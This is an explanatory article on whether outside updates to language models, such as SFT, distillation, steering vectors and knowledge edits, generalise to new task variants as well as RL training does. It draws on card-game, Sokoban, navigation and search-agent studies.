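# Do outside updates to a model match real training on new variants of a task?

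## What is compared: outside updates, training and new variants

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers learned during training. As the network runs, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then train it further for particular tasks. In one common method, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the answers that passed more probable.

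Learning by trial is slow and expensive, and other methods produce similar-looking results. An engineer can edit the weights directly, fine-tune the model on answers from a stronger model, add a vector to its activations, or apply a weight change that someone computed elsewhere. The resulting model may do as well as one that learned by trial on the problems used for fitting. Researchers disagree about what happens when the problem changes, such as when a game has a different rule or when the answer to a question has to be inferred from a new fact.

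An *outside update* is a change to a model's weights or activations that is derived from something other than the model's own attempts at the task. *Training on the task* means optimising a model on its own attempts, scored by success. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, sampled from the model from first token to last. A model does not attempt a fact as it attempts a puzzle, so for facts the comparison is with learning from ordinary text in which the fact holds. In both cases training is only a point of comparison, because trained models also get new variants wrong.

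### Four kinds of outside update

Knowledge editing is the most direct kind of outside update. An editor chooses one fact, such as a novelist's birthplace, finds weights that strongly affect the model's answer, and computes a small change to them that produces a new answer while changing other answers as little as possible.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a more familiar technique. Developers collect prompts with finished answers, from people or another model, and train the model to give those answers a higher probability. When a student model learns to match a teacher model's answers or token probabilities, this is also called distillation. Synthetic document fine-tuning applies the same idea to factual claims by training the model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

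Steering adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe choosing a concept, computing a vector for its direction among the activations, and adding that vector at particular layers as the model writes. The simplest method subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite ("Love" and "Hate", for example), and a more robust one averages such differences over many pairs. Subtraction gives a direction but not a strength, so *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) used 200 instructions to choose among five strengths, then scored the vectors on 800 others. Other methods find the vector by gradient descent on target answers. Such a vector is still an outside update if the answers came from elsewhere, because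 the label does not depend on whether the change is in the weights or the activations.

The last kind reuses the weight change from an earlier fine-tuning run. This change, called a task vector, is the model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. It can be added to another model with the same layout of weights, at full strength or scaled down.

### Imitation and reward

The card game General Points, which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built for *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, illustrates the difference between SFT and learning by trial. The model receives four cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. If the hand is J, 4, 6, 4 and the prompt gives the jack a value of 10, then 10+4+6+4 is a correct answer.

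SFT on that answer minimises a loss that Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, define as the average negative log-probability of the supplied answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i^*\mid x_i)$$

θ stands for the model's weights and N for the number of examples. Example i has a prompt xᵢ (the hand and the rules) and a supplied reference answer yᵢ\*; x and y\* without the index stand for any one pair. Dividing the sum by N gives the average over all examples. The term π_θ(y\*|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ writes exactly y\* in response to x. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in practice the loss is a sum with one term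 per token, and each token of the supplied answer contributes separately to the weight update.

Reinforcement learning (RL), the usual form of training on the task, maximises an average reward instead:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and 𝒟 is a collection of prompts without reference answers. The notation y ~ π_θ(·|x) means that the answer y is a rollout from the model itself, and r(x,y) is the reward for that answer, for example 1 if the formula is legal and equals 24 and 0 otherwise. The version in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model before RL began.

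Nobody can compute the average over all possible answers, so the algorithms estimate it from samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Lin and Hou use, draws a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the card hand succeed, the two successes get a value of about 1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. The update then makes the successful formulas more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that hand.

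In some comparisons, the "trained" model has already had some outside teaching before RL begins. The base models that Lin and colleagues used could earn hardly any reward at first, so the researchers ran ten steps of SFT on worked solutions before RL. Chu and colleagues also began RL from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

Both methods compute gradients and move the same weights with similar optimisers. It may then look arbitrary to call SFT on another's answers an outside update. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, give a derivation that shows where the difference lies. The gradient of the RL objective, without the drift penalty, is

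$$\nabla R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

and they rewrite the SFT gradient in the same form:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol ∇ denotes the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and the minus sign appears because SFT minimises a loss while RL maximises a reward. The new term **1**[y=y\*] replaces the reward, and equals 1 if the rollout matches the supplied answer exactly and 0 otherwise. For the card hand, a checker would accept either 4+4+6+10 or 10+4+6+4, but under SFT only the formula in the data gets 1 and the other gets 0.

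The division by π_θ(y|x) also changes how much rare answers count. In RL, an answer that the model writes once in a thousand tries makes up about a thousandth of the samples in the average. In the SFT gradient, the division cancels that rarity, so the supplied answer gets full weight however unlikely the model was to write it. Wu and colleagues suspect that this factor causes SFT's weaker generalisation, but that does not follow from the algebra alone.

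*GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and calls SFT a special case of on-policy RL, a label that can mislead. Learning is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the model in training and *off-policy* when they come from another source. The rewritten formula averages over the model's own rollouts, but every term except the one for y\* is zero, so computing the SFT gradient requires no sampling. What the model learns still comes from whoever wrote y\*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, between training on given prompt–response pairs and training on the model's own generations.

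One method close to that line is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The model writes several answers, a check discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. This counts as training on the task because, although the loss is the same as in SFT, the answers are the model's own and are scored by success. The training becomes more off-policy over time because the model changes while the set of answers stays the same.

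In the opposite case, Lin and colleagues took their worked solutions from a separate teacher model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on each task. These solutions come from outside the student, but the teacher arrived at them through its own attempts. If a student given them generalises well, the result supports the claim that written solutions can carry over what training produced. It does not show that the training was unnecessary, because the teacher had to be trained first.

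### When the weights come out the same

Suppose an outside update happens to produce exactly the weights that training would have produced. A model's output probabilities depend on its weights and its input and on nothing else, so the two models then behave identically on every prompt, including every variant that nobody has thought of yet. (This assumes that both run with the same software and sampling settings.)

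An outside update can reproduce a trained model exactly. Let θ₀ be the weights before training and θ₁ the weights after it. The task vector is θ₁ − θ₀. Adding it to the original weights is an outside update, and it gives θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₁.

Nothing in a model's weights shows whether they came from training, and no serious position in the debate depends on being able to tell. The dispute is about how to compute the update and from what information. Very many weight settings give the right answers on the trained case, meaning the tasks, prompts or facts chosen for fitting, and a procedure that uses only that case has to settle on one of them. These settings can behave very differently on other inputs, and even training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that behave differently there. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given procedure reaches a setting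 that acts like the trained model on those inputs.

### Five kinds of unseen variant

A test can use new problems without using a new variant of the task. If a researcher trains on some hands of cards and tests on fresh hands from the same deck under the same rule, the test is in-distribution, meaning that its inputs arise in the same way as the fitted data. A test is out-of-distribution when its inputs arise in a different way. An *unseen variant* is a related task absent from the fitted data, and it helps to sort such variants by what changes.

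Two of the examples below come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Lin and colleagues use it alongside the card game.

| Kind of variant | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | The wording or look of the problem; the right answer stays | "Face cards are worth ten" in place of "J, Q and K count as 10"; red cards after training on black ones |
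| Changed rule | A stated rule, and with it the right answer | The jack counts as 11; the Sokoban commands are 1, 2, 3, 4 in place of up, down, left, right |
| Harder instance | The size of the problem or the depth of the search | Five cards after training on four; a 10×10 grid with two boxes after a 6×6 grid with one |
| New combination or consequence | How familiar parts go together, or what follows from a fact | Two practised skills in one problem; a novelist's country of birth after an edit to the city |
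| Other domain | The subject matter | Questions on science or planning after training on mathematics |

The categories of variants overlap. Lin and colleagues call some variants "mixed", such as the one in which every face card counts as 12, because the new rule also produces numbers that the model never had to handle in training. The same problem affects the best-known test of a changed rule, in which Chu and colleagues train a model with all face cards counting as 10, then test it with jack, queen and king counting as 11, 12 and 13. A model can fail this test either by not applying the new rule or by making mistakes in sums with larger numbers.

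The hand J, 4, 6, 4 shows the difference between these failures. When the jack counts as 10, adding the cards works, since 10+4+6+4 = 24. When it counts as 11, the sum is 25, and a player needs a different formula, (11−6)×4+4 = 24. A model that has only copied the old answer writes 10+4+6+4 again. This still equals 24, but the hand no longer contains a 10, and General Points gives −2 for using a number that isn't among the cards. A model that uses the new value but still adds all the cards writes 11+4+6+4, which is legal but doesn't equal 24, and scores −1.

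A model that has learned the rule of the game takes the jack's value from the prompt and looks for a formula that fits. Finding one earns +5. The model could not have learned this formula by practicing on the same hand under the old rule, because there it gives (10−6)×4+4 = 20.

Setting the jack to 5 removes large numbers as a possible cause of failure. The sum is then 19, while 6×4×(5−4) gives 24 using only small, familiar numbers. A model that also fails here probably has a problem with the rule, not the arithmetic. The prompt states the rule in every version of the game, but if the sentence about face cards never varies during training, a model can reach a perfect score without using it.

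### The recovered share

Comparing raw scores on a variant can be unfair to the outside update, because the trained model usually loses ground there too. The *recovered share* corrects for this by dividing the gain from the outside update by the gain from training, on the same test:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{outside} - \text{untouched}}{\text{trained} - \text{untouched}}$$

"Untouched" is the score of the model before either change. A share of 1 means the outside update raised the score as much as training did, and 0 means it didn't raise the score at all. The first two rows of the table use invented scores. The other three apply the formula to scores from Hou and colleagues, who trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with RL and, separately, fine-tuned it on answers to the same problems from the larger Qwen3-14B.

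| Test | Untouched | Trained | Outside | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained case (invented) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Unseen variant (invented) | 20 | 60 | 30 | 0.25 |
| MATH500, mathematics | 63.6 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 1.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 9.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 | −0.22 |
| GroundCocoa, conditional reasoning | 34.7 | 34.8 | 33.2 | −15 |

In the invented example, the two models score the same on the trained case. On the variant, the trained model drops from 80 to 60. The share does not count that drop against the outside update, since it compares a gain of 10 points with a gain of 40.

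The real rows show the same pattern more strongly, but some of the figures can mislead. The borrowed answers worked as well as RL on MATH500 but made the model worse on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing would score about 10%, and a score of 1.1 probably means that the model often replied in a form the grader could not match. A share computed from such scores reflects both ability and answer format. The GroundCocoa figure of −15 is meaningless because RL gained only a tenth of a point there, and dividing a small loss by such a small gain gives a large negative number.

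The share is also unreliable when training produces only a small gain. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, RL raised the score on the changed card rule by 3.5 points, from 11.5% to 15.0%. If the test had 500 hands (an invented figure), the sampling error on that difference would be about 2 points, so a share calculated by dividing by 3.5 would be very imprecise. The problem is worse when training lowers the score, because the denominator becomes negative and more harmful updates get higher shares. For example, if the untouched model scores 30, the trained one 25 and the one with the outside update 20, the outside update's share is 2.0.

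Researchers met these problems earlier with a closely related measure. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from weak ones and reported the "performance gap recovered". The ceiling in this ratio is the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels. The floor is the weak supervisor's score, whereas the recovered share uses the untouched model's score. A value of 0 therefore means that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, though it may still have improved a good deal on its own starting point.

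*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid whenever the floor lies above the ceiling. Negative values are still informative when the denominator is sound. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found negative values for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. In their study, the data the supervisor learned from had a different distribution from the data it labelled for the student, so their result concerns poor supervision more than new variants.

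Even a recovered share of exactly 1 is weaker evidence of a match than identical weights, because two models that each solve 60 of 100 hands may have as few as 20 solved hands in common. In many studies, the share cannot be calculated because a score is missing. For instance, the results table of Lin and colleagues has no row for the untouched models, so readers can compare SFT with RL directly but cannot calculate the recovered share.

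Studies that edit facts usually have no trained model to compare against. If an edit changes a novelist's birthplace, the proper comparison is a model that learned the new birthplace from text during ordinary training. Researchers rarely build one, because that means repeating a large part of the original training to change one fact. Instead, they count how many consequences of the new fact the edited model gets right. This compares the edited model with the correct answers rather than with a trained model's answers, and a trained model might miss some of those consequences too.

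## The case that copied answers miss the rule

Many researchers think that fine-tuning on given answers fits a model to the case it was trained on without teaching it the skill needed to produce those answers. On this view, SFT in the card game would teach a formula for each hand, while RL would teach a procedure for finding one. The two models would look alike under the original rules but differ once the value of the jack changed.

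The argument starts from the SFT loss, which falls whenever the model gives the supplied answer a higher probability. A model that has memorised one formula per hand has the same loss as one that works the formulas out, provided both give the supplied text the same probability. The loss also doesn't penalise a model for ignoring anything that never varies in training, such as the sentence about face cards.

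RL, by contrast, rewards any attempt that passes the check. The attempts also draw on abilities the model already had, such as following the instructions in a prompt, and success should reinforce those abilities.

Only the point about reward distinguishes RL from SFT. When RL uses a single rule, the sentence about face cards is as constant as it is under SFT, and a model that ignores it gets the same reward. If RL still does better on a changed rule, something else must explain the difference, though Lin and colleagues attribute SFT's failure to the fixed prompt.

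### An early warning about imitation

An older form of this view concerned copying ChatGPT. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

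Results differed on tests with fixed right answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after broad imitation, against 31 for ChatGPT. Broad imitation copied ChatGPT's style much better than its facts. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as a second sample from ChatGPT (83%). Narrow imitation worked better. The same model scored 27 after fine-tuning on about 6,000 question–answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions.

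These results fit the view that copying helps on tasks the examples cover and elsewhere mostly transfers the form of the answers. But they are weak evidence about training on the task, because Gudibande and colleagues had no LLaMA model that learned from its own attempts. ChatGPT had a different and stronger base model, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap between ChatGPT and the LLaMA copies to what LLaMA lacked before fine-tuning. Trial and error is also unlikely to teach a model facts it has never been trained on.

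### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues ran the missing comparison between SFT and RL. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, some SFT so that it would answer in the right format. From that checkpoint, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal estimated computation for each. Their RL algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which differs from GRPO mainly in that it estimates the expected reward with a learned value function instead of the group's mean.

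The experiments used the card game General Points and V-IRL, a navigation task built on real street views. Each task had a text version and an image version. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions such as "turn left to face east" and "move forward until the destination is on your right". The 1,000 training routes came from New York City.

The rule changed in each task. The card game used the new face-card values described earlier, and every test hand contained at least one face card. In navigation, the model learned to turn by compass direction ("north", "southeast") and then had to turn by relative direction ("left", "slightly right"). The image versions also changed visually, from black suits to red ones in the card game and from routes in New York to routes around the world in navigation.

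| Task | What changes | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards 10 → 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face cards 10 → 11, 12, 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Compass → relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Compass → relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Black → red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
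| Navigation, images | New York → nine cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

All scores are percentages on the unseen variant. For the card game, this is the percentage of hands solved, and for the two navigation rows with a changed rule, it is the percentage of individual steps that were correct. RL raised every score and further SFT lowered every score. If we use the shared checkpoint in place of the untouched model, the recovered share is negative in all six rows.

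Chu and colleagues show results for the trained case as curves, without printed values. They note one exception, the image version of the card game, where SFT never matched RL even on the trained rule. Ten more SFT runs, with other learning rates and with parts of the network frozen, did not exceed 30%. Because SFT did not fit the trained case in that row, the row is weak evidence about whether a good fit carries over to new variants.

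The effects vary widely in size. On the changed card rule, the RL model still failed on 85% of hands. The world-wide navigation test has only 18 routes, two in each of nine cities, and the scores correspond to a drop from 3 completed routes to 2 with SFT and a rise from 3 to 14 with RL.

The drop in text navigation from 80.8% to 1.3% is the most striking result in the table, but it is slightly odd because the actions "forward" and "stop" are the same under both rules. Every route has some forward steps, and a model that had only kept its old compass words should still get those right. The 1.3% score suggests that SFT damaged more than the choice of turning words.

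In the image version of the card game, Chu and colleagues also checked whether the model had read the cards correctly. Recognition improved with more RL and got worse with more SFT. They suspect this is because a supplied answer contains many more reasoning tokens than tokens naming the cards, so the per-token loss makes SFT overfit the reasoning tokens and neglect the card tokens.

Some of RL's advantage depends on retries. After a wrong formula, a checking program reports the failure and the model may try again, up to five times in the standard card game. When Chu and colleagues varied that limit during RL, the gain on the changed rule was 0.48 points with one try, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. With a single try, RL taught almost nothing that carried over to the new card values. The main SFT runs had seen only perfect first answers, which seems an unfair disadvantage,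 so Chu and colleagues repeated SFT on the text card game with examples that included errors and the checker's messages. Performance on the changed rule still fell. They concluded that the memorising comes from SFT itself and not from its data, but the test doesn't fully support this because the new examples varied only the mistakes and kept the same rule.

In the sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule, the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but as 10 in the notes on output format. This may be an error only in the printed sample. But if the real test prompts had the same contradiction, a model that kept using 10 was following one of its two instructions.

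### What the starting checkpoint changes

Both branches start from a model that has already had SFT, so the experiment compares SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT. It cannot show that RL alone teaches a rule that SFT alone misses. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model produced rambling output in which the checker could find no answer to reward. RL also failed when it started from a navigation checkpoint that had received so much SFT that its accuracy on the changed rule was below 1%.

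Giving SFT and RL equal computation also means that SFT trains on more tokens. Chu and colleagues count six operations per weight for each training token, plus two for each token processed while the model generates its attempts. In the card game, they estimate six such generation tokens for every RL training token, so each RL training token takes 6 + 2×6 = 18 operations per weight, against 6 for an SFT token. The SFT branch therefore trains on three times as many tokens, all under one rule, so if too much SFT causes the harm, this design makes the harm more likely to appear.

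In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama model on the same tasks at many checkpoints during training, and added a second model and a third task. In the card game, the Llama model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its score on the changed rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140, then declined through the rest of SFT, while its accuracy on the trained rule continued to improve. RL from a later checkpoint recovered some of the loss but generally did not exceed the early peak. RL worked only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the trained hands and so produced both successes and failures for the reward to distinguish.

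*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same early peak, for example a fifth of the way through SFT. It also reports that RL restores performance on the variant but somewhat lowers it on the trained case.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary mathematics data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions and then applied RL to other mathematics problems. Its average on six benchmarks outside mathematics was 55.3 at the best SFT checkpoint, fell to 51.1 by the end of SFT, and rose to 54.6 after RL. The 3-billion-parameter version recovered much less, falling from 46.4 to 42.0 during SFT and rising to only 43.6 after RL.

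SFT on given answers can therefore improve performance on a changed rule, even in the task that made the opposite view popular. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that prolonged SFT on one rule weakens an ability that RL preserves or restores. This matters in practice because a developer who has only the trained case cannot locate the peak as Jin and colleagues did, by scoring the changed rule at every checkpoint. The usual warning sign of overfitting, a rising loss on fresh in-distribution problems, never appeared.

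### The implicit reward for unlikely answers

Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SFT might do this, starting from the gradient formula given earlier. The derivation takes two steps. For one prompt x with supplied answer y\*, write the SFT gradient as a sum over every possible answer y, in which only y\* counts. Then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability of that answer:

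$$-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last sum is an average over the model's own rollouts, so SFT behaves like RL with an implicit reward of 1/π for the supplied answer and 0 for everything else. This reward is 2 for an answer with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01.

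Suppose the data contain two answers to different prompts, A with probability 0.5 under the model and B with probability 0.01. In 100 rollouts per prompt, A appears about 50 times and B about once. Ordinary RL with a reward of 1 gives A a total reward of 50 and B a total of 1. The implicit reward is 2 for each A and 100 for each B, so both totals are 100, and B counts fifty times as much relative to A as it would in RL.

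A model converts each token's raw score into a probability, π. If each answer is a single token, the derivative of log π with respect to that token's score is 1 − π. SFT therefore pushes up the score of A, which has probability 0.5, with strength 0.5, and the score of B, which has probability 0.01, with strength 0.99. RL multiplies each push by the token's probability, which gives 0.25 for A and about 0.01 for B. The less likely answer, B, gets about twice A's push under SFT but about a twenty-fifth of it under RL.

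This would explain why copying favours the surface of an answer. A token can be unlikely because it carries an idea that the model lacks, or because the teacher happened to write "let" where the model would have written "suppose". The SFT loss pushes equally hard in both cases. The arithmetic supports a shift of emphasis towards text that the model would rarely write. For a single token, it does not support Wu and colleagues' stronger claim that the gradients are excessively large and unstable, because 1 − π never exceeds 1.

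Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\pi_\theta(y^*_{i,t}\mid x_i, y^*_{i,<t})\right]\log\pi_\theta(y^*_{i,t}\mid x_i, y^*_{i,<t})$$

Here y\*ᵢ,ₜ is token t of supplied answer i, and y\*ᵢ,<ₜ is the sequence of tokens before it. sg ("stop gradient") means that the optimiser treats the bracketed term as a constant. The change takes one line of code and needs no rollouts or reward.

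Wu and colleagues tried it on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. They also report RL results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so we can calculate a recovered share using the GRPO model as the trained model. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 15.92 | 0 |
| SFT | 18.01 | 0.13 |
| DFT, weight for the whole answer | 15.75 | −0.01 |
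| DFT, weight for each token | 31.58 | 0.97 |
| GRPO | 32.00 | 1 |

On this measure, training on copied answers produced an eighth of RL's gain, and a small change to the loss raised that to nearly all of it. Four other models also improved more under DFT than under SFT. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.88 to 12.63, and DFT raised it to 27.08.

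The table also shows a problem for the theory. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, so it directly supports a correction with one weight per answer. That version achieved nothing, because the probability of a long answer is so close to zero that almost no signal remains. The version that works applies the same idea to each token separately, which the derivation does not justify. DFT's success is good evidence that the standard loss wastes much of the information in the supplied answers, but weaker evidence that the implicit reward is the reason.

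The five benchmarks also contain new and often harder problems under unchanged rules, so they do not test a rule change like the revalued jack. The baseline was weak too, since SFT with the ordinary loss reached 29.16 when it used better worked solutions from a stronger model.

DFT is predictably weak at teaching new facts, because it gives very little weight to tokens the model considers unlikely, even when they are unlikely because the model doesn't know the fact. On Natural Questions, SFT raised the score from 31.24 to 36.62, while DFT lowered it to 30.14. SFT's heavy weight on unlikely answers does harm when a model needs to keep a general skill, but the model seems to need that weight to learn new facts.

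### Distilled search agents

The card game is a toy task, and its RL gains are small. *KARL* (2026) provides a larger test on a practical task. Researchers at the software company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. They trained it on two kinds of question: finding the one entity that meets several conditions, and writing a report from biomedical abstracts. Four other kinds served as unseen variants, including calculations from financial reports and step-by-step answers from software documentation.

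The researchers trained one model on both tasks by RL, using attempts sampled from an earlier copy of itself. To build a comparison model, they trained one expert per task by RL, collected 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt from the experts, and fine-tuned a fresh GLM 4.5 Air on those rollouts. They tested both models with and without parallel sampling, in which a model makes several attempts at a question, then reads its final answers and writes a combined one.

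| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air, untouched | 55.4 | 51.2 |
| RL, one attempt | 69.4 | 53.7 |
| RL, 3 parallel attempts | 73.0 | 59.6 |
| RL, 20 parallel attempts | 78.1 | 63.0 |
| Distilled, before the gain from parallel sampling | 69.1 | 59.4 |
| Distilled, after it | 75.3 | 59.6 |

Parallel sampling raised the distilled model's score by 6.2 points on the trained tasks but by only 0.2 on the other tasks. It raised the RL model's score by 8.7 and 9.3 points, respectively. The researchers conclude that the distilled model learned to imitate the experts' behaviour on particular tasks, while the RL model developed more general search skills.

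The starting scores make this less clear. If 59.4 is a single-attempt score, the distilled model beat the RL model on the unseen tasks by almost six points, and the RL model needed three attempts to catch up. If 59.4 already includes a few parallel attempts, the two models were about equal at that stage, and the gap appeared only as the number of attempts grew. Either way, the RL model's advantage is that it gains more from further attempts. Combining attempts helps only when they differ in useful ways, so the distilled model may have repeated itself on unfamiliar questions. That would still be a shortcoming, but a narrower one than lacking the skill.

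RL on a single task also did not carry over reliably. With one attempt per question, the model trained on finding entities averaged 51.3 on the four unseen tasks, compared with 51.2 for the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air. The model trained on biomedical reports averaged 53.3 on those tasks, but it scored 42.2 on entity questions, below the starting model's 44.7.

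## The case that better examples close the gap

The failures described so far may come from the training examples rather than from copying itself. In the card game, for example, the face-card rule never varied during training. On this view, SFT teaches whatever its examples require. Copying should teach a model what another model learns by trial and error, if the examples vary the rule, show the reasoning and include many diverse solutions. Researchers can test this by keeping the SFT loss, changing only the data, and checking whether scores on unseen variants rise.

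### Following the old instruction

Lin and colleagues first reproduced the collapse that Chu and colleagues had found. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers without reasoning. For General Points, they drew 10,000 examples from Chu and colleagues' data. For Sokoban, they used a search program to solve 6×6 puzzles with one box, which gave them 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with a correct next move.

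Both models did well under the trained instructions. Under new instructions, accuracy typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The prompt template uses the same face-card rule throughout, so this collapse doesn't depend on the contradiction in Chu and colleagues' printed sample.

A model can fail a variant because it ignores the new instruction or because it can't solve the puzzle. Lin and colleagues separated these causes by measuring whether each response was valid. A Sokoban move is valid if the new prompt allows that command, even if the move is bad. A card answer is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal formula, even if the result isn't 24. Validity started high and fell quickly during SFT in every case except Qwen2.5-7B on the card game, where it stayed moderate.

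The researchers then built "fake environments", which show new instructions but score answers by the old ones. In one of them, the prompt lists the movement commands as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the program accepts only up, down, left and right. A model that follows the prompt scores zero. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, close to their 98% and 92% on the trained case. In the card version, Llama solved 68% of hands, compared with 71% on the trained case. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they did it by following the old instructions.

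Qwen2.5-7B is an exception here too on the card game. It solved 61% of hands under the trained rule, 23% when face cards counted as 5, and 1% in the fake environment. It had mostly stopped using the old values but still couldn't find a correct formula with the new ones, so a fixed prompt doesn't explain most of its failures.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

The obvious remedy is to vary the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as commands and stated their meanings in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards, for example by setting all three to 8, or by setting the jack to 7, the queen to 8 and the king to 9.

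Separately, they replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning from the RL-trained teacher, sampling 16 responses per problem and keeping the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by Qwen2.5-7B in the Sokoban rows and by Llama in the card rows.

| Test | Bare answers | Bare answers, varied prompts | Worked reasoning | Worked reasoning, varied prompts | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
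| Sokoban, trained case | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Commands 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 89 | 80 | 98 | 69 |
| Commands \*, &, 1, M | 0 | 84 | 22 | 100 | 55 |
| 10×10 grid, two boxes | 19 | 9 | 28 | 40 | 10 |
| Cards, trained case | 71 | 82 | 96 | 97 | 92 |
| Face cards 5 | 0 | 64 | 91 | 93 | 87 |
| Face cards 11, 12, 13 | 0 | 6 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Numbers from 14 to 19 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 82 | 65 |
| Five cards | 1 | 0 | 18 | 23 | 37 |

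Varied prompts fixed most of the failures on renamed commands, without any change to the loss. They didn't help with harder puzzles, and they slightly hurt performance in Sokoban. They also did little for the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures in that earlier study, but with bare answers the score on that rule was 6% for Llama and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

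Worked reasoning raised Llama's score there to 86%, even though the training data contained only one face-card rule. This suggests that some of RL's apparent advantage over SFT comes from the format of the response. An RL model writes out its reasoning before it answers, whereas a model trained on bare answers has to produce a formula immediately. When both reason first, SFT does about as well as RL or better on most of these tests.

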